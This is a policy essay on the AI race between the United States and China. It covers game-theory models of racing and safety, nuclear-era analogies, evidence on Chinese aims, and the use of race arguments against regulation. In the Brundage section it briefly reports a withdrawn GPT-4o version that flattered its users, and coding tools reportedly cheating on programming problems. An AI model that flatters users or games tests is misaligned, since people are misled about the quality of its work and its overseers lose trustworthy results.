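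The historical examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues give are suggestive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published their results. Once the American and British governments felt sure that a bomb was possible, they spent heavily to build one quickly. The first test went ahead although some of the physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, which their calculations suggested was very unlikely. In October 1957, the Soviet satellite Sputnik showed the public that the United States had a close rival, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American satellite project. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. But the researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model and inferred *m* from how confident people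 sounded at the time, so the cases don't test the model.

One of the extensions by Armstrong and colleagues fits AI better than their original model, which assumes that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. In practice, several companies deploy models at once. If the loser's care counts as much as the winner's, each team bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness. With μ = 1, *e* = 1 and no luck, two ignorant teams then choose *s* = 0.25, and the risk rises from 50 to 75 percent.

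### When safety research backfires

All these models end after one move. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race that unfolds over time. In each period, two states can wait and perhaps learn more, or use the technology immediately. A state that uses it can choose the most powerful version it can build or a weaker one it understands better. Both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

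In one worked case, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. The states' choices depend on the chance that each use of the most powerful version causes a disaster. Above about 20 percent, neither state uses the technology while one is ahead, and if the laggard catches up, they choose the weaker version. Below about 17 percent, both use the most powerful version they have at every stage. Reducing the risk from just above 20 percent to just below 17 percent therefore makes an eventual disaster more likely, because the states start using a technology they had been avoiding. This effect, known as risk compensation, disappears once the technology becomes safe enough.

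This result gives little support today to the case against safety research. Risk compensation occurs only when states are holding back from the most dangerous version. When enmity is high, they are often using it already, and in that case any improvement in safety reduces the risk. The finding matters most in a calm period, when a partial fix could persuade a cautious government that an autonomous weapon is ready.

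Stafford and colleagues also argue that a large lead does not always make a race safer. If the laggard is too weak to win even by cutting corners, it gives up and the race is relatively safe. If it has a fair chance and badly wants to avoid losing, it gambles with technology it barely understands. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is some way back near the end of a race and so has the most reason to take a short cut. The leader may then take more risks itself, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. In that situation, the danger falls when the laggard catches up.

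A lead therefore makes the race safer if it is big enough to make the other side stop trying. The American lead is well under a year, over a rival with capable models and many developers, so it isn't obviously big enough. If enmity is high, a lead of that size may instead make the laggard desperate. *Safety Not Guaranteed* gives no way to convert months of lead into the levels of knowledge it uses, so this is a judgement based on resemblance.

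### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

Racing advocates often treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) works out when that is true. In its model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to build AGI receives a payoff of *A* and the second receives *B*. If either accelerates, the added danger lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, below one half, of building AGI first.

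Against a patient rival, accelerating raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is greater than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Take *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, so that the gain is 2. One country's payoffs are then:

| What happens | Payoff if *c* = 1 | Payoff if *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
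| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| It holds back alone | 3 | 1 |

When the penalty for danger is 1, a country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. When the penalty is 3, it does best by copying its rival. Abraham and colleagues call this second case a coordination game, and this kind is usually called an assurance game. Both sides prefer mutual restraint and will keep to it if they trust each other, but a country that expects its rival to race will race too.

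The same payoffs determine how much trust is required. Holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back is greater than the gain from racing divided by *c*. That threshold is two in three in the example, and it would fall to one in ten if the danger were greater and *c* were 20 instead of 3. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma has this structure.

Companies can face the same problem. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield examined the role of cooperation in responsible AI development in 2019, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) credits them with the point that firms may all spend less on safety than they would like while their positions in the race stay much the same. Each would spend more if it knew the others would too.

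A policymaker who mistakes an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma will see no point in talking to the other side. Arms-race framing encourages this mistake because it makes *A* − *B* look enormous and usually omits *c*. It also treats the rival's choice as fixed, whereas *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

Abraham and colleagues may even make racing look better than it is. Their model assumes that one country's racing creates all the danger, so a second country adds none by joining. If the second country did add danger, and this outweighed what it gained by racing, it would do better to hold back even when its rival was already accelerating. Then no country would have a reason to race, as AI Impacts suspected.

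Real countries choose more than once, and in a repeated version of the game, restraint can last even when the prize is tempting, provided that steady development brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. The closer AGI seems, the less those interim benefits count. Predictions that it will arrive next year therefore make cooperation harder, even if they are wrong.

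In newer models, what rivals can see of each other matters more. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that choose how fast to advance while the threshold for safety rises. The firms race for ever if the risk is low and don't race at all if it is high. Pacing, the deliberate slowing of progress so that safeguards can keep up, is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. This is consistent with Armstrong's result because ignorance can calm rivals who have no agreement, while rivals who have one need to see whether the other is keeping it. *The IAEA Solution* describes a possible bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards of leadership are high, the bargain works only for some sizes of gap between the two.

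### How far the assumptions hold

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. If it instead reduces speed by only a fraction *k* of a unit, the same derivation gives *s* = μ/(2*ek*). With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, lowering *k* from 1 to 1/2 removes the 50 percent risk completely. Extra testing before release probably slows a team only a little, because it need not delay research, while a halt to training probably slows it a lot. Some precautions may even save time. Abraham and colleagues note that haste could cause small accidents, and that a public backlash could then slow the work. The models are more convincing about precautions that delay research than about constraints on release.

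The assumption that each country acts as one player is weaker still. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments set the pace for their companies. But American companies also race each other, and their enmity is over money and reputation, so ending arms-race rhetoric wouldn't by itself make them careful.

The third assumption is that a disaster harms everyone equally. If much of the damage falls on outsiders, a developer has less to fear from its own mistakes. If a disaster still leaves both teams with a quarter of the value of success, then with μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5 the risk rises from zero to 25 percent. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may fear disasters more than autocracies do, and find that a democracy takes less care against an autocratic rival than against another democracy. At the other extreme, *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that only the careless player bears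 the risk. Stafford and colleagues found that their main results still held when most of the harm fell on the state that used the technology, although that ought to discourage carelessness.

### People playing a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment with a race of this kind. It analyses the choices of 338 participants, who played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency.

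A winner could lose all their earnings to a setback. The risk of this was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that players' taste for risk, measured separately, would explain who was careless. The data supported neither prediction, and many people chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90 percent.

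Players did respond to each other. In a level race, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. When both had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. The second result is fragile because it barely reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis and missed it in another.

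This gives some support to the idea of a desperate laggard, but Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed. Every participant was in a race, so the experiment can't show how careful the same people would have been without a rival. Apart from any advantage in the race, two players who both chose Unsafe earned 2 units each in that round, compared with 1 each if both chose Safe. The researchers did not vary the language of the instructions, as a test of arms-race framing would require. The participants were members of the public playing for small stakes, with no colleagues, regulators or voters to answer to.

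### Brundage on competition between companies

Miles Brundage's essay for Perry World House, *Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster*, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a written policy in 2025 under which they might relax their safeguards if others did. That is close to the strategy of the players who copied their opponent's last move. This strategy can also encourage care. In a simulation that Fernández Domingos and Han based on their game, players who started with Safe and then copied their opponent did best when the maximum risk was 90 percent. The policies become dangerous when one company relaxes its safeguards, or when the others wrongly believe that it has.

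Brundage's second piece of evidence is that companies began releasing finished models sooner. By 2025, companies' documents for new models described outside testing lasting from a few days to a few weeks. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held a finished model back for many months. Brundage accepts that testers had become more efficient, but argues that this can't be the whole explanation, because companies would then have fixed more of the known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and people reported that coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code cheated on programming problems.

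The argument is plausible, but it doesn't isolate the effect of competition. Newer models do more and have more users, so people may find more faults in them even if testing is just as good. The argument also doesn't separate rivalry with China from rivalry between companies in California. Brundage's examples of hurried release come from American companies with American competitors close behind, and in the GPT-4o case the company lost some of the time that rushing was meant to save.

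Brundage worries more about the same habits in military use. He expects governments to find it harder to be cautious as their rivals automate, and he describes a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than people can intervene. He compares this to the stock market crash of 2010, when trading programs reacted to each other in much the same way. Better-tested systems would lower that risk, but a government has the strongest reason to skip the tests when it believes its rival is about to deploy an automated system.

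## Is the rival really racing? Germany, the missile gap and China

A government that skips tests because it believes a rival is about to overtake it may be mistaken. The argument for racing assumes that China is trying to build AGI first and will carry on whatever the United States does. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission that called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, told Reuters in November 2024 that "China is racing towards AGI", but the commission's report gave no evidence of it. American scientists and officials have been just as sure about a rival before. In the early 1940s they feared a German atomic bomb, and in the late 1950s a huge Soviet missile force, but neither existed.

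### The German bomb

The fear of Germany was reasonable at first. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in December 1938, and Germany still had some of the best physicists in the world. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. He then helped write a warning to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941.

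Eight months later, Germany decided against a crash programme of its own. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), the armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the physicists working on the bomb thought it would take three to four years to build, too late to affect the war. Arms factories also needed the raw materials and workers. German physicists carried on with small-scale research. The US Army took charge of the American work that same summer, so almost all of the Manhattan Project took place after Germany had decided against a crash programme.

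The Americans didn't know this. They knew how capable German physicists were and assumed Germany was building a bomb. A Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that building one as insurance made sense even if the danger was small. Continuing the work after the danger had gone is harder to defend. In the autumn of 1944, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, learned from a British colleague that there was no German bomb programme to deter. He resigned, the only scientist to do so. Daniel Ellsberg, the nuclear planner who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, wrote in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* that the threat of deportation kept Rotblat from telling colleagues, who might have followed him, why he was leaving.

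When Germany surrendered in May 1945, everyone else learned what Rotblat already knew, but the work didn't slow down. By then years of work were nearly finished, and the bomb could still be used against Japan. The project tested its first bomb in July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August. Szilard and about 70 colleagues petitioned President Truman that July to use the bomb only if Japan first refused to surrender, and reminded him that its original purpose had been defence against Germany. The petition had no effect on how the programme ended. A letter from scientists had helped to start it, but General Leslie Groves, who ran it, had already shut scientists out of many decisions about targets and use.

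### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. In November the Gaither Report, which a panel of experts wrote for President Eisenhower, warned of a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour. The danger was specific. A few hundred Soviet missiles could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to strike back. Ellsberg, who joined the RAND Corporation at the time, recalled what the Air Force and the CIA expected in 1958 and what a new intelligence estimate found in 1961:

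| | Intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| Soviet, forecast for 1960–61 | several hundred |
| Soviet, forecast for later in the 1960s | thousands |
| Soviet, as found in 1961 | 4 |
| American, in 1961 | about 40 |

All four Soviet missiles were at one site, Plesetsk. Nikita Khrushchev was bluffing when he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Ellsberg thought the number mattered less than what it implied about Soviet aims. The Soviet Union could have built many more missiles during the only years when a surprise attack might have worked, and it had chosen not to. Ellsberg and his colleagues had based years of analysis on the assumption that Moscow was bent on conquest as Hitler had been, and that choice undercut it.

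Secrecy made the mistake harder to correct. Army and Navy analysts doubted the gap, but they had little influence. When the new estimate arrived, officials classified it above Top Secret, so many of the people who had cited the gap couldn't find out that the estimate no longer showed one. In a speech in October 1961, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric let the Soviet Union know that the United States knew there was no gap. But the build-up went on, and by the end of the decade the United States had more than 1,000 land-based intercontinental missiles. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the gap in 1960, and historians still disagree about whether he believed in it.

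The same thing had happened a few years earlier with aircraft. From 1954 to 1957, American estimates put Soviet long-range bombers in the hundreds, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. In 1956 the Soviet Union had about 30 of the bombers that caused the alarm.

These cases are famous because the fear turned out to be false, so they can't show how often such fears are false. Before 1914 Germany really was building battleships to challenge Britain. After 1945 Americans underestimated the Soviet Union, expecting it to take about ten years to build an atomic bomb when it took four. The false alarms about Germany and the Soviet Union do show that a programme begun out of fear of a rival can easily continue after the fear has gone. A country that starts a crash programme for AGI because of China should expect to keep it going even if the evidence about China changes.

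### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear history is an imperfect guide to AI. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) accepts that both technologies give individuals enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But a launched missile does its damage within half an hour, while any harm from a released model comes later and indirectly, through people who use it for crime, sabotage or weapons. Gibbons quotes two other experts who see no nuclear equivalent to the public release of a powerful technology that anyone can use and improve.

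The Manhattan Project belonged to the government, while the leading actors, money and know-how in AI are mostly private, as Poneman argued in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024). In 1942 a few men in Berlin could end the German bomb effort with a single decision, but nobody in Beijing could end Chinese AI so simply, because dozens of companies work on it. Proving that China wasn't racing would remove a justification for speed, but American companies would still have a commercial motive to compete with each other.

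The evidence also differs from that of 1958, when analysts were guessing at hidden missiles. Many Chinese developers publish their methods and let anyone download and test their models, so outsiders know fairly well how good the released systems are. The best of them trail American models by well under a year. It is still unclear what the Chinese state wants these systems for. That is harder to determine than the number of missiles at Plesetsk, because a programme to build AGI may look much like ordinary work on better general models.

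### What Beijing says it wants

American alarm about Chinese AI dates largely from 2017, when China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan called for China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion). That target was ambitious for an industry but very small for a technology about to transform the world. The plan also called for a fuller system of AI laws and ethical rules.

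China's most detailed current national AI strategy is the "AI Plus" initiative, which aims to use AI in manufacturing, health care, science, education and government. It doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, and its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide use rather than superhuman intelligence.

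The newest evidence is more mixed. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths" towards AGI. Transformer reads this as a sign that Beijing hasn't committed to one approach. That reading is fair, but a government with no interest in AGI would not have mentioned it.

In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, the China specialist Kyle Chan argues that Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in the physical world. The following month, Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers do not aim to achieve AGI. By his account, Chinese laboratories save computing power by favouring designs that switch on only part of a model for each word it processes. To win users, they give their models away, and downloads of Chinese models on Hugging Face have overtaken those of American ones. In robotics,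 the Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robots that learn from the physical world are a main target of a new $138 billion state-backed investment fund.

These races are weaker evidence about China's intentions than they appear. A laboratory short of chips will look for efficiency whether it wants AGI or a better shopping assistant, and better robots need more capable models. The adoption plans are stronger evidence. A government that believed the first country to AGI would dominate the world would probably concentrate its scarce chips in one or two laboratories, but Beijing has made no concerted move to pool computing power for a single project. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party asks what the technology can do for its goals five years from now.

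### Money and chips

China's spending supports the same conclusion. Chan reported that Alibaba, one of the country's largest AI companies, planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. On average, each of the four would spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

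But low spending doesn't prove a lack of ambition. American export controls keep the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them out of China, and Chinese start-ups have less money. Without the most advanced printing machines from the Dutch company ASML, Chinese factories have to make leading-edge chips by repeating steps on older equipment, which wastes chips and raises costs. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer chips and less capital, it would make no sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on computing power and AGI. If she is right, China's restraint is partly a response to these shortages and could end if they ease.

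The scarcity may ease. Chinese chipmakers and factories linked to Huawei aim to increase output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years. Huawei's newest AI chip is due to reach 750,000 units in 2026. Chan expects individual Chinese chips to stay well behind Nvidia's for the foreseeable future, although Huawei partly makes up for this by linking many of them together. Spending on AI could also grow quickly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan in AI investment, which equals the 2017 plan's target for the value of the whole industry by 2030.

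### Founders, soldiers and regulators

The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all named AGI as their companies' goal, so it is false that nobody in China is trying to build it. But a company wanting to build AGI is different from a state wanting to build it first and use it to dominate others. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to build it. Zhu Songchun, who leads an institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, think that true AGI needs a body that acts in the physical world. If they persuaded the government, China would be working towards AGI in a way that American comparisons of language models hardly measure.

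Military use is a better reason for American concern than talk of AGI. Chan noted that China's armed forces and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five AI races between the two countries, including one to build AI into national security organisations. China could win that race with models a few months behind the best, if its armed forces adopted them faster. Chinese AI could therefore be dangerous even without a Chinese crash programme for AGI, and an American crash programme may not address that danger.

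China's AI rules fit poorly with an all-out race. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with regulators before offering many chatbots and similar services to the public. This slows public deployment, though officials designed it largely to control political content. Rapley observed in *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (2026) that the government has also pressed employers to slow job losses and has created a formal domestic AI framework, which it offers to trading partners as a model.

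Restrictions make up only a small share of the changes in Chinese AI policy, however. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) trained a program to classify whether a policy directive widened or narrowed an earlier, related one. In AI policy from 1980 to 2024, it found 36 expansions and 10 restrictions under Hu Jintao, and 1,147 expansions and 86 restrictions under Xi Jinping. Restrictions fell from 22 percent of these changes to 7 percent. The count gives a major law the same weight as a minor adjustment, and it stops before AI Plus. Still, it shows China promoting AI energetically while regulating it, which contradicts both the Western picture of steadily tightening control and the hope that Beijing is holding AI back.

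### Who tells the story of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 warning about race rhetoric, goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026). He argues that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.). He can accept that China wants to lead in AI, that it competes with the United States and that DeepSeek wants AGI, and still deny that the two states are racing toward the same goal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an argument that a real race to AGI does exist, but mostly between American companies.

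If the story of the race is American, the next question is who spread it. *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, takes up that question in a study of technology companies and their allies as "power brokers". Lu's companion article in Transformer shows the method, which is to trace the story from 2017 through newspaper advertisements, essays, white papers, congressional testimony and submissions to the government. Each statement is set beside what the speaker wanted at the time and what they gained, and the story is then compared with Chinese plans and the views of China specialists.

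In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that the warning "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on American technology such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House panel that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and his company won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal.

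Anthropic and Nvidia both appealed to the race with China but asked for opposite policies. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip exports so that China couldn't build powerful AI first, while Nvidia called the controls misguided and argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world. The premise of a race supports both policies equally well, so it is little help in choosing between them.

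Part of the story came from people with no commercial interest in it. Transformer traces the Biden administration's view partly to researchers and foundations worried about catastrophe, who thought that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give its first owner lasting dominance. Its account includes Open Philanthropy, since renamed, which is Transformer's own main funder. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the resulting belief that whoever gets to AGI wins has taken hold in most Washington think tanks and among policymakers. The Trump administration has been less consistent. One of its AI advisers, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a "distraction", and Rendall and colleagues point out that the administration has allowed the sale of some of Nvidia's advanced chips to China. A government sure that it was racing China for world dominance would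 be unlikely to allow sales that could help China catch up.

This history is good evidence of motives but weaker evidence of effects. The researchers chose the quotations, so they can't be used to tell how often companies invoked China compared with other arguments, or whether officials would have reached the same view anyway. The companies' interests are a reason to give their testimony about China little weight, but their claims could still be true, so the case against the race story depends on the evidence from China.

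### Hidden aims, changing aims and capabilities

Defenders of the race premise can answer that public plans are weak evidence about secret ones. Hitler's decision of 1942 was secret, and so was the true size of the Soviet missile force. A Chinese government that had decided to build superintelligence would have good reason to publish plans about hospitals and factories instead. Some signs would be hard to hide, though. Leading researchers would stop publishing, many chips would move to unexplained sites, and government money would flow into one project. Rendall and colleagues find less secrecy and fewer technology controls so far than in the nuclear arms race. However, China told leading figures in AI to avoid travelling to the United States, according to a Reuters report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. This may mean that the work is becoming secret, or only that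 Beijing fears its experts would leak commercial knowledge or face arrest.

China's aims can also change faster than an American programme could respond. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI, and nothing in AI Plus rules that out. The evidence that China isn't racing comes largely from a period when its companies lacked chips and AGI seemed distant, and both conditions are changing. The new Five-Year Plan mentions AGI, which may be an early sign of a change in aims. The plan covers 2026 to 2030, when some forecasters expect AGI to arrive.

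The strongest reply to the critics is that a country can reach AGI without aiming for it. If improving general models step by step leads to AGI, companies that want a better coding assistant will reach it just as companies that want a superintelligence will. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that a small lead could grow very quickly once one side automates AI research, and that China therefore has good reason to watch American progress closely. On this view, a rival less than a year behind is dangerous whatever its published plans.

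That is a good reason to watch Chinese capabilities and protect American ones, but it doesn't show that China would keep up its pace whatever the United States does, as the premise requires. Chinese laboratories train their models partly on the answers of American ones. Chan thinks this explains only some of their success, and he credits them with real innovations. If American progress slowed, Chinese progress would therefore slow somewhat, but it wouldn't stop. Rapley reports Beijing's attitude as being that the Americans are welcome to slow their own AI if it worries them, but that China has no intention of slowing down to help. The evidence supports the view that China will keep advancing a few months behind for its own reasons, not that it is determined to reach superintelligence first.

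### How the belief can make itself true

A country can start racing because it wrongly believes that its rival is racing. The Soviet Union did this with biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. Soviet leaders wrongly assumed that the Americans were ahead and would cheat, so they cheated first and built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

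Chips are the clearest example in AI. China has wanted its own chip industry for decades, and in 2014 it set out to lead the world in every major part of it by 2030. Chan argues that American policy then "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from its chip supplier in Taiwan, and the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, partly because it feared that China would get to AGI first. Beijing responded with what Chan calls a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make almost everything at home. Nvidia supplied at least 90 percent of China's AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies supplied 41 percent. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the chip-printing machine that China can't buy, although commercial use is probably years away. The new Five-Year Plan promises "extraordinary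 measures" to overcome the controls.

China does have a Manhattan Project, but its goal is chips, and American efforts to win the race helped bring it about. The controls may still have been the right choice, since they have slowed Chinese AI in the near term and protect the American lead. But they have also given China a stronger reason to build the computing power that a real race to AGI would need, and in time they will leave Washington with less to threaten or offer.

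The belief also affects politics inside China. If the contest is an assurance game, each American announcement of a race gives Beijing a reason to race too. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* describes Chinese leaders as open to sharing what they have learned, while many people in the American government and AI industry reject cooperation with China outright. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection by Cambridge researchers and others, warns of a self-fulfilling race. Almost a year before it appeared, the White House declared in the first line of its AI Action Plan that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. Transformer reports that a Chinese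 participant there said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

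## How the race argument is used against laws and release rules

American officials and companies also use the idea of a race against guardrails at home. Six kinds of brake can delay the deployment of a model, and each has its own version of the argument to contend with:

| Brake | How it can delay deployment | The race argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal rules | Developers must meet certain duties before or after release | China won't bind its own companies in the same way |
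| State laws | A state sets duties for developers whose models people use there | Fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down |
| Liability | Developers who may have to pay for harm have reason to test for longer | The same, since much liability comes from state law |
| Testing before release | Outside testers find dangerous abilities while there is time to fix them | Waiting for a test gives the rival time |
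| Company release rules | A developer holds a model back until its safeguards meet a standard | A less careful rival will release a similar model anyway |
| Public opposition | Politicians and companies fear losing votes or customers | Losing to China would be worse than the harm people fear |

The race argument sometimes causes a decision, but officials also use it to justify decisions they have made for other reasons. The timing and the kind of law being opposed help to distinguish the two cases.

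### Federal orders and voluntary testing

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the closest thing the United States had to a federal law on frontier models. It required developers of the largest models to report them to the government and share the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to sustain "America's global AI dominance". He told officials to suspend, revise or rescind anything done under Biden's order that hindered this policy. The text of Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), doesn't mention China.

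A week after the repeal, when the Chinese company DeepSeek had just alarmed investors with its R1 model, the White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same" (quoted in Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). But the Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised the repeal, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, so Sacks was using China to justify a decision that Trump had already made.

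Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," as quoted by Nover (2025) in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*. He warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks, as Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported in *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit*. He also told the Europeans not to work with authoritarian regimes that used AI for surveillance and military power. China and the Europeans signed the summit's document on "responsible" AI, but the United States did not, according to Broadband Breakfast's *JD Vance Rails Against 'Excessive' AI Regulation in a Rebuke to Europe* (2025). The document was a statement of principle, so China gave up little by signing it.

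Testing before release remained voluntary under both presidents, although in 2026 the Trump administration considered requiring it. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the government's response. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was studying an order under which such models would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe". But the order Trump issued in June merely invited companies to give the government early access. CAISI, the government's AI testing body, had already signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it now signed them with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI too.

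On 12 June, however, the government used export controls to block people who weren't US citizens from Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. So national security can be a reason to restrict deployment as well as to hurry it. The administration objected to general rules for developers, but it was willing to intervene when a particular model looked dangerous.

### The attempts to override state laws

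Most American rules on AI come from the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on them as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. LawAI, a legal research group, says the moratorium would have overridden all state laws aimed specifically at AI and replaced them with "essentially nothing". Ordinary laws that also apply to AI, including much of liability law, would have survived.

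Senator Ted Cruz made the China argument. That month he announced a hearing on "Winning the AI Race" and said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the moratorium was the top priority of major technology companies such as Microsoft and Meta, and that its supporters included Sacks and another White House adviser, Michael Kratsios.

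Members of Trump's own party opposed the moratorium, as did Democrats. Republican dissenters said it would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). A majority of Republican governors wrote to Congress against it. So did a group of parents whose children had died as a result of online harms, as PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports. Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed with Cruz to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws, but the deal collapsed during the final night of voting. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

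That count exaggerates how many senators wanted states to regulate AI. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* names Thom Tillis as the only senator to vote against removing the clause, so Cruz himself voted to remove it once he had lost. The dissenters objected because of children, jobs and federalism. They didn't deny that the United States was in a race with China, but they thought these mattered more.

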